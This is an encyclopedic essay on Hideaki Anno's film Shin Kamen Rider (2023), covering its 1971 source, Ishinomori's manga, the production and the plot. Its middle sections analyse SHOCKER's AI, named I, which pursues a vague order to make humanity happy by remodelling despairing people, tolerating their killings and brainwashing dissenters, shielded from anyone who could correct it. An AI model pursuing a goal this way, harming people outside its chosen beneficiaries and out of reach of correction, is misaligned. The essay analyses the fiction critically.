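# Shin Kamen Rider (2023) and the AI That Pursues Human Happiness

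## The film, its 1971 source and its story

*Shin Kamen Rider* is a 2023 Japanese superhero film written and directed by Hideaki Anno, best known for the animated series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*. It reboots the story of Kamen Rider ("Masked Rider"), a motorcyclist with the powers of a grasshopper who first appeared on television in 1971. His enemy is SHOCKER, a secret society directed by an artificial intelligence named I. SHOCKER's founder told the AI to lead humanity to happiness, and it tries to do so by giving monstrous powers to people in despair. This villain interests people who think about AI because safety researchers would suspect a misspecified objective, which is a goal stated so that a system can satisfy it while defeating what the person who set it wanted.

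SHOCKER in Anno's film stands for Sustainable Happiness Organization with Computational Knowledge Embedded Remodeling. The villains in the 1971 original were simply called Shocker, and they wanted to rule the world.

### The series of 1971

*Kamen Rider* belongs to tokusatsu, the Japanese tradition of live-action drama built around special effects, which also produced Godzilla and the giant hero Ultraman. The first series ran for 98 episodes between 1971 and 1973. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Kamen Rider*, its hero is Takeshi Hongo, a racing motorcyclist and biochemist with an IQ of 600. The organization Shocker kidnaps Hongo, rebuilds him as a cyborg and adds grasshopper DNA, but he escapes before it can brainwash him. In nearly every episode he fights another of Shocker's agents, most of them half human and half animal. Shocker's long-term plan is to turn everyone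 into obedient cyborgs and mutants. In the meantime it tries to destroy Tokyo, hunts for Nazi treasure and builds a cobalt bomb.

According to Zimmerit's *Kamen Rider*, the series began in June 1970, when the Mainichi Broadcasting System asked the studio Toei for a programme to rescue a Saturday evening slot, where a rival's comedy was drawing almost a third of the audience. Toei's first draft had a gym teacher fighting a syndicate, already named Shocker, that wanted to take over Japan. Shotaro Ishinomori joined only in September, as designer of the hero, after Toei had come up with the conquering enemy. The series is therefore not a simple adaptation of his manga (a Japanese comic), though people often describe it that way.

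Ishinomori contributed a darker hero. In January 1971 he proposed a man in a skull helmet who gets his powers by much the same process as the monsters he fights. The network objected that showing a skull at dinner time would make families feel sick. Ishinomori drew more than 50 alternatives and chose a grasshopper, partly because its face looked like a skull to him and partly because an insect suited a hero whose enemy destroys nature. At the time, people in Japan were protesting industrial mercury and cadmium poisoning. The redesigned hero still shared his origin with the monsters, and Anno's film depends on that connection.

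The series gained a second Rider because Hiroshi Fujioka, who played Hongo, fell from his motorcycle while filming the tenth episode and could not work for six months. The network wanted to kill Hongo off, but the producer Toru Hirayama refused. He had Hongo leave to fight Shocker abroad and brought in a photographer named Hayato Ichimonji as his replacement.

The early episodes of the 1971 series opened with a narrator telling children that Hongo is a remodelled human, that Shocker is an evil secret society plotting world conquest, and that Kamen Rider fights it for human freedom. Kato (加藤, 2024) quotes this narration in *サブ・カルチャーにみる「正義」の変化*, a study of how the idea of justice changes over the franchise. In the series, Shocker has roots in Nazi Germany and rules by fear. Kato observes that the series never defines what justice is. It presents an evil first and treats the opposite as good,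 so freedom is good because Shocker takes it away. This works well enough while the enemy wants something that every viewer recognises as bad.

### Ishinomori's manga and Big Machine

The network had asked for a manga to run alongside the broadcasts, and Ishinomori drew it himself. It begins much like the series and then diverges. Shocker sends twelve more Riders after Hongo, and they mortally wound him. One of them, Ichimonji, regains his conscience after a blow to the head and continues the fight, guided by Hongo's surviving brain. Anno took the film's ending from the manga, not the television series.

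The manga also gives Shocker allies in government and, in its last story, a computer. Silverman (2021), in *The Winter 2021 Manga Guide*, a set of reviews of the English edition, writes that Shocker plans to turn all of Japan's citizens into mindless slaves by manipulating the government. A young man in the same story is dying of leukaemia because his parents were in Hiroshima when the bomb fell. Shocker's scientists could find a cure but don't care to. Ishinomori's Shocker has the means to relieve a great deal of misery but no interest in doing so, whereas Anno's SHOCKER does want to relieve it.

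The commander behind this last scheme is Big Machine. The fan-written Kamen Rider Wiki's *Big Machine* describes him as a fighter with a fully mechanised body who takes on both Riders in person. He intends to use a separate supercomputer to brainwash the population under a plan called the October Project. Silverman does not mention Big Machine by name, but her account of the plot agrees with the wiki's. The manga therefore contains at most part of the idea of a thinking machine that sets Shocker's course, since it has a mechanical leader and a powerful computer, both serving the old aim of control.

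Silverman reads the moral as being that science is neither good nor bad until someone decides how to use it. That fits the October Project, but it fits the AI named I less well, because SHOCKER's founder did decide how the AI would be used and chose a purpose that few people would object to.

Ishinomori did write about artificial minds elsewhere. In *The Broad Spectrum of Shotaro Ishinomori's Manga*, Mitsuru Sugaya, a manga artist who once worked for Ishinomori's company, reads *Kamen Rider* as a warning about the misuse of biotechnology and the ruin of the environment. Sugaya names *Android Kikaider* (1972), whose robot hero has an incomplete "conscience circuit", as the work that bears on AI. Anno seems to have borrowed from a third series, *Robot Detective* (1973), which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ishinomori Shōtarō* lists among the creations that carry Ishinomori's name. Its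 hero is a robot policeman called K, and K is also the name of the robot in Anno's film that observes the world on I's behalf. The film's machines therefore come at least as much from the rest of Ishinomori's work as from Big Machine.

### How Anno came to make the film

Anno, born in 1960, was the right age for the first broadcasts, and he made a Kamen Rider fan film in 1978, while still at high school. In *With Shin Kamen Rider, Hideaki Anno realises a childhood dream*, Haddick (2023) traces Anno's attachment partly to the original's darkness, both figurative and literal. When he talked about the series for Amazon Prime, Anno dwelt on the low lighting and how the Rider's eyes glowed in it.

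Accounts differ on when Anno began. Film Combat Syndicate's *SHIN KAMEN RIDER Announced With ‘Shin Godzilla’ And ‘Shin Ultraman’ Writer* (2021) dates the start of development to six years before the announcement, or 2015. CINEMORE's *“Shin Kamen Rider” embraces modernity* gives 2016. In that account, Anno handed a memo to Muneyuki Kii, a producer he knew from the *Evangelion* films, the project got under way in the second half of 2017, and Anno delivered a plot to his associate director, Katsuro Onoue, at the start of 2018. Both dates may refer to the same memo.

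Toei wanted to release the film in 2021, for the fiftieth anniversary of the series, but the pandemic prevented that. Instead, the studio held a press conference on 3 April 2021, fifty years to the day after the first episode. Zimmerit's *Before Hideaki Anno* reports that Toei announced three anniversary projects that day, with Anno's last. An unrelated *Shin Kamen Rider* had come out in 1992. Anno writes "Shin" in phonetic script, so it can mean "new", "true" or "god". The word also links the film to *Shin Godzilla* (2016) and *Shin Ultraman* (2022), his earlier reworkings of tokusatsu classics.

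The main shoot ran from 3 October 2021 to late January 2022. Kii told the premiere audience that extra filming had continued until 4 January 2023, and the production announced that the film was finished on 7 March, ten days before it opened. This was tight even for a director known for working late, and CINEMORE notes that crews are rarely still filming while the cast gives promotional interviews. The film opened in selected Japanese cinemas on 17 March 2023 and across the country the next day. Amazon Prime Video has streamed it abroad since July 2023 under the title *Shin Masked Rider*.

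Anno said at the 2021 press conference that he had loved the Rider, like almost every schoolboy of the time, and wanted "to give back a little for the great gifts I received". CINEMORE also quotes him as wanting to bring the world of the masked hero into the present and to make something that people could enjoy without having seen the original.

None of this explains why SHOCKER became an organisation for happiness. Neither Anno nor his producers appear to have said why in public, and the production kept the story secret until the release and, to some extent, afterwards. The change was certainly deliberate, because the publicity advertised it. In May 2022 the production released a poster whose English text rewrites the old opening narration line by line. The remodelled human becomes an "augmented human being", the evil society bent on conquest becomes "an all-loving secret society that pursues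 happiness for humanity", and the Rider, who used to fight for human freedom, has pledged "to ensure human beings stay human".

That last substitution follows from the one before it. Kato argues that the original Rider's cause is whatever Shocker opposes. If the same is true here, a hero whose enemy wants people to be happy needs something else to defend. On the poster, he defends humanity as it is, which is much harder to argue for than freedom from Nazis.

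### The story

SHOCKER kidnaps Takeshi Hongo, a clever and withdrawn young motorcyclist, and turns him into an Augment (Aug), a superhuman with animal traits, in his case those of a grasshopper. Ruriko Midorikawa, who has deserted SHOCKER, frees him before it can brainwash him. Her father, a SHOCKER scientist, explains that he chose Hongo as a weapon against the organisation. Hongo had wished for power ever since a suspect killed his father, a policeman. His new strength comes from prana, which in the film is the life energy that powers Augments and carries a person's soul. The Spider-Aug then kills Dr Midorikawa and seizes Ruriko. Hongo rescues her and takes the name Kamen Rider.

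Two government agents propose an alliance against SHOCKER that includes sharing intelligence about its activities. Hongo and Ruriko accept and go after the Augments one at a time. They defeat the Bat-Aug. The Wasp-Aug turns out to be Ruriko's friend Hiromi. Hongo refuses to kill her, so one of the agents shoots her, using another Augment's venom.

Then Ruriko's brother Ichiro wakes as the Butterfly-Aug. A stranger murdered his mother, and he intends to send every human soul to another world, the Habitat Realm. Hongo and Ruriko confront him and lose. Hayato Ichimonji, a photojournalist whom SHOCKER has turned into a second Grasshopper-Aug, maims Hongo before Ruriko undoes Ichimonji's brainwashing. Soon after, the K.K.-Aug, part mantis and part chameleon, kills her, and Ichimonji kills the K.K.-Aug. Ruriko has left a message in Hongo's helmet, with a code that can stop her brother.

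Hongo returns to confront Ichiro. A squad of Grasshopper-Augs ambushes him on the way, and Ichimonji, now Kamen Rider No. 2, helps him. They wear Ichiro down, pull off his helmet and force Hongo's onto his head. Inside Hongo's helmet, Ichiro meets Ruriko's soul, and brother and sister reconcile. The fight has used up Hongo's and Ichiro's prana, and both die.

Afterwards the agents give their names as Tachibana and Taki, the names of the Riders' two helpers in 1971. They bring Ichimonji the repaired helmet, which holds Hongo's soul. Ichimonji agrees to keep fighting SHOCKER and rides off talking with his dead friend.

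Hongo and Ruriko spend the film fighting people to whom SHOCKER has given powers, and their final opponent is a grieving man with a plan of his own. Nobody fights the AI, I, which still has its instruction when the film ends. SHOCKER also survives, and Ichimonji is left to oppose it.

Morrissy (2023), in *Hideaki Anno Says His Future Is Blank Slate for 1st Time*, reports that Anno told an audience in April 2023 that he had kept the ending open for a sequel, with the working title *Shin Kamen Rider: Masker World*. According to an Oricon news report, carried in English in the EvaGeeks forum's *Shin Kamen Rider* thread, the sequel would have the Japanese government develop an artificial intelligence on the level of SHOCKER's, politicians and bureaucrats join SHOCKER, and Ichimonji fight the result. Anno added that readers of Ishinomori's manga would recognise the title at once. They would presumably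 recognise the plot too, since the manga also puts a powerful computer and a compromised government on the same side. He said he would make the film if Toei asked, though for the moment he had no plans and wanted a rest.

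## How SHOCKER's AI turns its instruction into a plan

Ruriko, who grew up inside SHOCKER, explains where the organisation came from. A billionaire, whom the film never names, created several artificial intelligences, gave them their instruction and killed himself. One of them, named I, has guided SHOCKER ever since. The government agents also keep a file that describes SHOCKER as a group that takes in desperate people and brainwashes them. The audience therefore learns about the AI's reasoning largely from people who want to destroy it.

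The most detailed written accounts of that reasoning are on two fan-written wikis, the Kamen Rider Wiki and TV Tropes, which catalogues storytelling devices. Both mix the film with its prequel manga and paraphrase more than they quote, so their wording may not be the film's own.

### The order and the founder's death

The Kamen Rider Wiki gives the founder's last order as "lead all of mankind to happiness". In the TV Tropes version, he asks his AI to bring mankind to happiness no matter what. These are probably two English renderings of the same scene, but the wording matters. If the order covered all of mankind, an AI that helps only a chosen few fails to carry it out. If the founder added "no matter what", he waived in advance any objection to kidnapping. Neither version defines happiness or forbids hurting some people to please others. The official 2022 poster gives only the aim of happiness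 for humanity.

The founder, played by Suzuki Matsuo, appears briefly in a flashback. TV Tropes describes him as composed and rather modest, not fanatical. He speaks to his machines as if they were people and credits them to humanity's collective progress, saying that he only drafted the designs. Before shooting himself, he gives his SHOCKER ring to the robot K. The film does not explain his reasons.

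The founder's death matters to the plan as much as his words do. If he had lived, he could have seen the first Augment commit murder and told the AI that he had meant something else. SHOCKER also kills people who might have corrected the AI in his place. It has hardly any rules, but it punishes betrayal, which includes trying to take over the AI, and the Spider-Aug acts as executioner. Dr Midorikawa turned against SHOCKER after realising that prana could only ever sustain a handful of Augments, a serious flaw in any plan to make humanity happy this way. The Spider-Aug strangles him within the film's first ten minutes.

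The billionaire founded SHOCKER, and the AI inherited the organisation along with its instruction. A viewer could easily think the AI was the founder, because it is in charge for the whole story. The GamerBraves review credits the billionaire, as does the Kamen Rider Wiki, although the wiki lists both among SHOCKER's leaders. TV Tropes describes the AI as the nearest thing SHOCKER has to a leader and explicitly not its founder.

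### What the AI can see

The AI, called I, runs on an array of servers and cannot go out to observe the people it is supposed to make happy, so it relies on robots. The first was J and the second is K, named after the letters that follow I. K's full title is Outside-world Observation Autonomous Artificial Intelligence. TV Tropes points out that the name I is a pun, since it sounds like the English "eye" and the Japanese word for love, *ai*. The second meaning may be why the poster calls SHOCKER "all-loving".

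K is courteous to everyone, including SHOCKER's enemies. He chats with Ruriko twice in the film, and she never attacks him. After the Wasp-Aug's death, he tells the K.K.-Aug that he is waiting, hoping Ruriko and Hongo will come back. He does nothing to stop the K.K.-Aug from killing Ruriko. When an Augment dies, K puts white flowers in his breast pocket, though according to TV Tropes he probably doesn't understand what mourning is for.

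If K reports what he sees, the AI knows a good deal about the harm its Augments do, so a lack of information cannot explain why it continues. It may not understand what it observes, as K's flowers suggest, or it may understand but disregard the victims because its plan is for other people.

### Why it chose the despairing

According to TV Tropes, the founder wanted the AI to understand the human mind, find out how people overcome adversity, and lead humanity to happiness. The AI concluded that the best course was to help people at their lowest point rather than raise everyone's happiness.

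According to the same account, the founder's main goal was to learn how people cope with despair and to help them through it. Where the AI seems to misread its instruction, it may therefore partly be following his emphasis faithfully. That emphasis is respectable, since hospitals treat the sickest patients first and many charities look for the people who are worst off.

TV Tropes notes that SHOCKER could have offered its recruits psychological care, but it turns them into superhuman mutants instead. This treatment is already in the organisation's name, where "Computational Knowledge" refers to the AI and "Remodeling" to the surgery. The fan accounts leave open whether the founder chose the name or it came later. If he chose it, he had decided on the surgery before the AI decided whom to treat. If it came later, the surgery could have been the AI's own idea.

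SHOCKER's motto is "If you want to be happy, be", a line popularly credited to Leo Tolstoy. TV Tropes takes it to mean that happiness starts in a person's own mind and does not depend on outside things. That is an odd motto for an organisation that gives people claws and wings, but it suits the other half of SHOCKER's policy, which is to let each Augment decide what happiness is.

### Whom SHOCKER recruits and what it permits

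K gives priority to people who have suffered greatly. The Midorikawas came to SHOCKER this way, after a stranger stabbed Ichiro's mother. A recruit who becomes an Augment can choose an animal, and after that SHOCKER mostly leaves the person alone. The organization develops the technology and finds the members, but it has no clear chain of command above the foot soldiers. The Augments share no common goal, and each runs a separate operation. CINEMORE likewise notes that each Augment who confronts Hongo puts forward their own theory of happiness.

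This explains why Hongo fights the Augments one at a time, as the hero of a weekly television series would. TV Tropes argues that the film has a better excuse for this than the series had. The Augments are busy with their own happiness and mostly don't notice or care what he does to the others.

They also describe the AI as sorting actions by whether they make someone happy, not by whether they are good or evil. An Augment who enjoys killing therefore poses no problem for it, and apparently only treason would disqualify such a person.

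Not everyone in SHOCKER gets this freedom. The foot soldiers, whom it calls Low-Class Members, joined willingly, but SHOCKER has since erased their wills. They wear identical masks and rarely make a sound. The government's file attributes their condition to brain surgery and prana. It is hard to tell whether they are happy, because they can no longer answer for themselves.

The two Riders don't fit the rule very well either. Neither man volunteered. Hongo had at least lost his father, but Dr Midorikawa picked him for his own reasons. The film doesn't show what despair, if any, qualified Ichimonji. One of the agents' reports also mentions 11 kidnapped schoolchildren. TV Tropes infers that these became the 11 Grasshopper-Augs who later ambush Hongo, though the film does not confirm it.

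SHOCKER takes people who never asked for help, and it uses some of them to protect itself. The AI's conclusion does not obviously require either. A planner could justify both as means to an end, because SHOCKER can't rescue anyone from despair if its enemies destroy it, but the same reasoning would excuse almost anything.

### What the manga adds

The prequel manga, *SHOCKER SIDE*, gives the organisation a longer and more political history. Anime News Network's encyclopedia entry under the manga's Japanese title, *Shin no Yasuragi wa Konoyo ni Naku*, lists nine volumes and a run in the magazine *Young Jump* from December 2022 to May 2025. The last three volumes retell the film, according to MangaUpdates' *Shin no Yasuragi wa Kono You ni naku*. Anno did not write the manga. Siliconera's *Shin Kamen Rider Shocker Side Spin-off Manga Announced*, published before the film opened, names Kyuri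 Yamada, creator of the science-fiction manga *AI no Idenshi* ("Genes of AI"), as the writer and Akeji Fujimura as the artist. The manga is official, but a detail that appears only there is weak evidence of what Anno meant in the film.

In the manga the founder is Daizo Ishigami, an investor who expects AI to bring about an industrial revolution. His group rescues Faust Network from bankruptcy. Faust had worked on brain-computer interfaces with money from DARPA, the American military's research agency. Ishigami cares more about its AI, so he buys the company outright and spends heavily on research. This produces the AI called I, which soon surpasses human understanding. Ishigami decides to use it for the world's happiness only after he sees what it can do, and he sets up SHOCKER to do so. He gives his final order and kills himself shortly after K replaces J.

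Ishigami's decision looks worse because he had a machine that nobody could understand before he had a purpose for it. Anyone who came after him therefore couldn't ask what he meant by that purpose or work out how the machine had interpreted it.

The people he left behind soon disagreed about the mission. The Faust executives ran SHOCKER for profit, trafficking in human beings and supplying weapons to several armies. K and a scientist named Ivan Tawanovitch, whom others in SHOCKER called the Despair Faction, wanted to recruit people who had suffered. Dr Midorikawa and his family sided with them. The Despair Faction killed the Faust executives and took over the Japanese branch, and the trafficking and arms dealing reportedly stopped. A conflict with the American branch followed.

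The film therefore shows the reformed SHOCKER, if the manga is any guide, after the idealists have beaten the profiteers. According to TV Tropes, Tawanovitch was holding to the organisation's original purpose. Yet SHOCKER still kidnaps and murders under people who sincerely believe in its mission, so greed can't be its main problem.

The coup also gives K a different role in the manga. He watches and makes conversation in the film, but here he belongs to the winning side of a violent struggle over what the founder's order meant, and he can fight when he has to. Helping people in despair became SHOCKER's policy in Japan partly because its supporters eliminated those who disagreed.

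### Different accounts of the AI's mistake

Viewers agree that something went wrong between the instruction and the plan, but they disagree about what. In one common summary of the film, the AI misinterprets its creator and decides that mankind can find salvation only in subjugation. The foot soldiers and SHOCKER's plan to brainwash Hongo give this reading some support, but it fits the Shocker of 1971 much better, since that organisation wanted a world of obedient cyborgs. The film's AI gives SHOCKER's most powerful members a lot of freedom, which an AI bent on subjugation would be unlikely to do.

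Ichiro plans to bring people happiness by killing them so that their souls can travel to another realm. The In Review Online review attributes to the AI the belief that this is the best way for people to achieve happiness. But during the final battle, Ichiro tells Hongo that he also means to use the plan against SHOCKER, which he blames for the deaths of his father and sister. It would be odd for the AI to have chosen a plan that Ichiro intends to use against its own organisation. More likely, SHOCKER made Ichiro powerful without asking where his idea of happiness would lead.

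The confusion is understandable because the film divides the old villain's role among several characters. The founder started the organisation, the AI guides it, and Ichiro sits on a throne and fights the heroes at the end. In *What Is the True "Masked Rider"?*, Yokoyama (2023) treats Ichiro as the replacement for the original series' supreme villain, who turned out to be Satan. Yokoyama argues that Anno turned the devil into a human being who only hoped to make the world better. This reading fits Ichiro as the final opponent, but it leaves out the AI that supports him.

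Brian Hioe, in *A Stylish, Humanistic Take on a Classic Franchise*, describes SHOCKER as something like a religious cult in pursuit of "universal, utilitarian human happiness". He also complains that its members have conflicting goals and no coherent ideology. His description fits the founder's instruction, while his complaint fits the plan the AI made from it. A utilitarian usually adds up everyone's wellbeing and tries to maximize the total. If the AI instead selected people in despair, as TV Tropes says, and let each of them define happiness separately, their goals would likely conflict.

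The TV Tropes account therefore explains more of the film than the others. It accounts for the recruits' unhappiness, their freedom and their lack of a common aim, and it is consistent with Ichiro's plan being one Augment's project. It fits the kidnapped and brainwashed members less well. It can also tempt readers to blame the AI for caring too much about the worst-off.

### An example with numbers

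An example with invented numbers can test whether that blame is fair. Suppose one person in a group of 100 is in despair, with a wellbeing of 0, and the other 99 are each at 6. SHOCKER turns the despairing person into an Augment, which raises their wellbeing to 8. The Augment then harms ten of the others, lowering each from 6 to -1.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen person | 0 | 8 | +8 |
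| Ten victims, added together | 60 | -10 | -70 |
| Everyone, added together | 594 | 532 | -62 |
| The lowest level anyone has | 0 | -1 | -1 |

A utilitarian would reject the plan because the total falls by 62. Someone who cares only about the worst-off would also reject it, because the lowest level drops from 0 to -1 and ten people are now there. The plan looks good only under a rule that counts just the chosen person, who gains 8. The flaw is therefore that the plan ignores everyone who was not chosen, not that it gives priority to the worst-off.

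Priority for the worst-off can be a stricter standard than the utilitarian one. If the Augment harms just one person, the total rises by 1, because a gain of 8 outweighs a loss of 7, and a utilitarian would accept the result. Someone who prioritizes the worst-off would still object, because one person is now at -1, and nobody was that badly off before. An AI that really put the most desperate first would have to check whether its Augments made anyone else even more desperate.

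Repeating the rule makes the outcome worse. After the first round, the ten victims are the most desperate people, so SHOCKER recruits one of them. Suppose that every new Augment rises to 8 and pushes ten more people from 6 to -1, while the earlier Augments do no further damage. After nine rounds there are nine Augments at 8, nine untouched people at 6 and 82 people at -1, all of them candidates for the next round. The total has fallen from 594 to 44, but by its own count SHOCKER has gained 80 points.

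## What the people chosen by the AI do with their powers

Ten victims per Augment is a low estimate for the film. With the bodies SHOCKER gave them, the Wasp-Aug brainwashes an entire town, and Ichiro, the Butterfly-Aug, sets out to remove the soul of every living person.

### What remodelling does to a person

An Augment lives on prana and can go without food or water. BreezeWiki's *Prana*, a copy of a page from the Kamen Rider Wiki, describes prana as an energy in all living bodies and in the air, which Dr Midorikawa discovered while he worked for SHOCKER. Hongo misses eating, though. He remarks that an efficient body is boring, and he still cooks for Ruriko while they are in hiding.

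Augments absorb prana from the air or take it from other living things. The turbine in Hongo's belt needs a strong wind, so he transforms while riding his motorcycle at speed or falling from a height. He becomes human again by releasing the surplus prana. The Spider-Aug can't change back. An Augment who uses up too much prana dies, and the body dissolves into foam. The soul can survive because it is a particular sequence of prana, which a suitable device can store. Ruriko alters Hongo's helmet to do this, and Ichiro's plan for humanity depends on the same fact.

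According to TV Tropes, the helmet also acts on Hongo's fight-or-flight response and overrides his aversion to violence. In his first fight, he crushes faces and tears bodies apart before he understands what SHOCKER has done to him. But the helmet doesn't seem to make him want to kill. Later, after killing the Spider-Aug, he stares in silent horror at the blood on his glove.

SHOCKER lets people define their own happiness, but apparently only if it trusts them not to leave. It uses brainwashing to deal with dissent. Its scientist Ivan Tawanovitch had a method that drove people insane, and BreezeWiki reports that prana improved it. Hongo escaped before SHOCKER could brainwash him, so it made sure to brainwash Ichimonji, who still occasionally says that something isn't right. The 11 Grasshopper-Augs who ambush Hongo have even less freedom. They move like a swarm, never speak and can't return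 to human form. According to TV Tropes, SHOCKER preferred a mass-produced squad to another powerful individual who might rebel. The foot soldiers have no will left.

### Four Augments and their ideas of happiness

The Spider-Aug enjoys killing humans and regards this as the happiness that SHOCKER provides. He cannot understand why Hongo, a fellow Augment, doesn't feel it too. During the opening chase he blows up two trucks with his own foot soldiers at the wheel.

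His despair appears only in the prequel manga. There he is a gay man named Masa, who loved a boy called Kousuke. Other people persecuted Kousuke until he killed himself, and Masa blames himself for not defending him. He burns his own face and comes to hate humanity, himself included. SHOCKER offers him a way to stop being human. At first he still wants to keep children safe and is kind to the young Ichiro, but he loses even that after further surgery. If the manga is a fair guide to the film, his grief came from other people's cruelty, and SHOCKER made him much more capable of cruelty himself.

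Neither the film nor the manga seems to give the Bat-Aug a comparable tragedy. He is SHOCKER's head of biochemical research, and he resents Dr Midorikawa because prana has won more recognition than his own work. His idea of happiness is a "perfect virus" that would let him control anyone it infects and kill them whenever he likes. He trusts people so little that he guards his laboratory with robots instead of foot soldiers.

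The Scorpion-Aug kills for pleasure. She kills dozens of government soldiers before sustained gunfire brings her down, and she never meets Hongo. The manga calls her Shiori, hints that a parent betrayed her, and makes her something like a big sister to Ichiro. The film shows her too briefly to convey any of this. Her venom matters more to the plot than she does, because it can kill other Augments and the government loads it into bullets.

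One of those bullets kills the Wasp-Aug, Hiromi. She believes that people are happiest as slaves, and she enjoys having them serve her. She has already brainwashed a town with a machine and hopes to do the same to the world. Her subjects may well feel happy, since she controls what they feel. The AI's rule of choosing people in despair doesn't explain why she was chosen, because SHOCKER grew her in an artificial womb and raised her. She had no earlier life for the AI to rescue her from, and she presumably learned what happiness was from the people around her.

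CINEMORE points out that the Augments' theories can sound reasonable, with aims such as ending food shortages or reducing pointless conflict. But Ruriko calls these theories dangerous because they let certain people manage everyone else. Her criticism fits the Bat-Aug and the Wasp-Aug best. The Spider-Aug and the Scorpion-Aug want to harm people rather than manage them.

### Why SHOCKER cannot remodel everyone

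During her last fight with Hongo, the Wasp-Aug powers her transformation by draining the prana from the lieutenant fighting beside her, and he dies. This is a small example of the problem that turned Dr Midorikawa against SHOCKER.

According to TV Tropes, Ruriko explains his reasoning. Ordinary people produce the prana in the air, and Augments consume it. A few Augments can live off a large population without anyone noticing, but if SHOCKER made too many, the air would no longer hold enough prana and they would have to take it from people by force. Each death would reduce the supply further, and humanity would eventually die out.

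Suppose, as an invented example, that one Augment needs as much prana as 1,000 ordinary people give off. Then at most one person in 1,001 can be an Augment, or about 8 million in a world of 8 billion. Remodelling anyone beyond that creates a shortage, because it adds a consumer of prana and removes a producer. So although SHOCKER's full name begins with "Sustainable", its treatment works only while almost nobody receives it. Dr Midorikawa thought SHOCKER could support only a handful of Augments, so each must need the prana of far more than 1,000 people.

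According to TV Tropes, Dr Midorikawa and Ruriko also rebelled because they wanted to stop Ichiro. The two reasons are compatible. Dr Midorikawa had found the energy that made the Augments possible, and his son intended to use it to empty the world of people.

### Ichiro and the Habitat Realm

A stranger stabbed Ichiro's mother, Shoko, at random, leaving her brain-dead, and she later died. Her husband tried to save her through his own research and failed, then joined SHOCKER and brought Ichiro with him. In the manga, the young Ichiro is a gentle boy who tries to stop his new friends, the future Spider-Aug and Scorpion-Aug, from killing people. He becomes the first prana-based Augment only because someone shoots him and his father operates to save his life. In the film, Ichiro is cold and calm, and the Spider-Aug's death merely amuses him.

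An unsigned character profile on the website AnimeManga gives the fullest account of Ichiro's reasoning. He hates violence and thinks people will always hurt each other because the boundaries between selves keep them from truly understanding each other. He therefore wants to free everyone's prana from their bodies and gather it into a single consciousness in the Habitat Realm, where there would be no death, injustice or misunderstanding.

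Nobody could stab a stranger's mother in such a world, but only because Ichiro would have ended the life of every mother, even those in no danger. He is still the most sincere of the Augments, since he wants to save people while the others want pleasure, power or revenge. His aim, like the founder's order, covers all of humanity.

The film shows Ichiro's method on a small scale when a special operations unit raids his lair. He draws out their prana and leaves their bodies unmarked. According to BreezeWiki, the men die with peaceful smiles, without knowing that they have died. An observer who judged happiness by people's faces would count this as a success. But their prana goes to the Habitat Realm, which Ruriko calls hell. Whether or not Ichiro is right about what it feels like there, the men never agreed to go, and they can't leave because prana cannot return to the body it came from.

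AnimeManga adds that Ruriko once shared her brother's goal and broke with him because his plan would erase the individual self. If so, they disagree about more than whether the Habitat Realm is pleasant, because Ruriko thinks nobody would be left there to enjoy it.

Ichiro seems less sure that the Habitat Realm is salvation after the K.K.-Aug murders Ruriko to avenge the Spider-Aug. He senses her death, comes close to tears and decides to send SHOCKER there sooner than he had planned. Sending his enemies there as revenge is odd if he believes it will save them.

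It is also unclear how he would do it, since Augments seem immune when he extracts prana. He may not need to extract theirs, because if Ruriko's account of prana is correct, the Augments would run out of it soon after he had removed everybody else.

### The resemblance to Evangelion

Anno had already made a story about merging humanity in *The End of Evangelion* (1997), the film that concluded his television series. In it, the Human Instrumentality Project dissolves people's bodies and joins their minds so that nobody has to be lonely or incomplete. Shinji Ikari, a teenage pilot, experiences this state but chooses a world of separate people instead, although he knows they may hurt him.

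TV Tropes says Ichiro's project somewhat resembles Instrumentality in *Evangelion* and calls him a dark mirror of Shinji. It also says he partly resembles Shinji's father, Gendo, who helps bring about Instrumentality because he wants to be with his dead wife again. In Review Online's review places the film closer to *Evangelion* than to Anno's *Godzilla* or *Ultraman* because both its hero and villain are trying to come to terms with life and death.

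The similarity between Ichiro's plan and Instrumentality depends partly on what happens to a soul in the Habitat Realm. AnimeManga describes a single consciousness without egos, which is very close to Instrumentality. According to BreezeWiki, the Habitat Realm can preserve the sequence that makes up a soul, much as Hongo's helmet does. That sounds more like storing souls than merging them, and it would make Ichiro's world a compulsory afterlife.

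The two stories also differ in who gets to choose. In *Evangelion*, Shinji can refuse the merger after he has tried it, and other people can return if they want to. Ichiro decides for everyone, and nobody can come back to their body. Shinji has to talk himself out of the merger, while Ichiro changes his mind only after the Riders force Hongo's helmet onto his head and his sister speaks to him.

Ruriko planned to bring her brother Ichiro's soul into the helmet, but it holds only two souls, and Hongo, who is dying, also needs a place. She doesn't mention this when she invites Ichiro to stay, which suggests that she meant to give up her own place. Ichiro, who had been ready to decide the fate of every soul on Earth, notices and refuses, giving up his own soul so that Ruriko and Hongo can keep theirs. He leaves her in Hongo's care and dies on his broken throne.

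### Hongo, Ruriko and Ichimonji

Hongo has much the same reason as Ichiro to hate the world. His father died in front of him while trying to help a man who had become violent, and Hongo tells Ichiro that they both lost a parent to senseless violence. His father's death made him want to be as strong and kind as his father, and to protect people.

In AnimeManga's profile, Ichiro wants to change the world so that nobody suffers, while Hongo argues for changing oneself and insists that nothing in life is meaningless. The profile is weak evidence for the exact dialogue, but Hongo's conduct supports its account of his views. He tries to spare the Wasp-Aug, and he bows his head in silence after killing an enemy. His grief is as deep as Ichiro's, but he doesn't think it entitles him to decide how other people should live. Bleeding Cool draws a similar contrast between the hero and the villains, who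 share his crisis but try to force their version of happiness on the world.

Ichiro could fairly reply that changing oneself would not have saved his mother. Hongo doesn't have a complete answer. He fights rather than using his resolve as an excuse to let violence happen, but he can only protect the people he reaches in time. Ichiro wants a guarantee against violence, and the only one he can find is a world without people.

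Ruriko comes closest to saying what happiness is. Like Hiromi, she came from SHOCKER's artificial womb, and she envied Ichiro because he appears in a family photograph and she does not. In her farewell message she says that riding behind Hongo taught her what Ichiro must have felt as a boy, riding behind their father. Her time with Hongo made her truly happy, though neither had set out to make the other happy. The Spool's *Shin Kamen Rider skillfully splices love, thrills, and wisdom* (2023) interprets the message as showing a guarded woman learning to let herself feel. When Ichiro asks whether Hongo and Ruriko are a couple, Hongo says they are not, but that they trust each other.

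Ruriko undoes Ichimonji's brainwashing and asks him to become a Rider and help Hongo, giving him a choice that SHOCKER never did. When Hongo asks him to join the fight, he declines, and Hongo goes on alone. Ichimonji later comes to help by choice. He claims to like solitude, but Hongo's death almost breaks him, and he recovers only when he learns that both his friends' souls survive.

### The heroes' own methods

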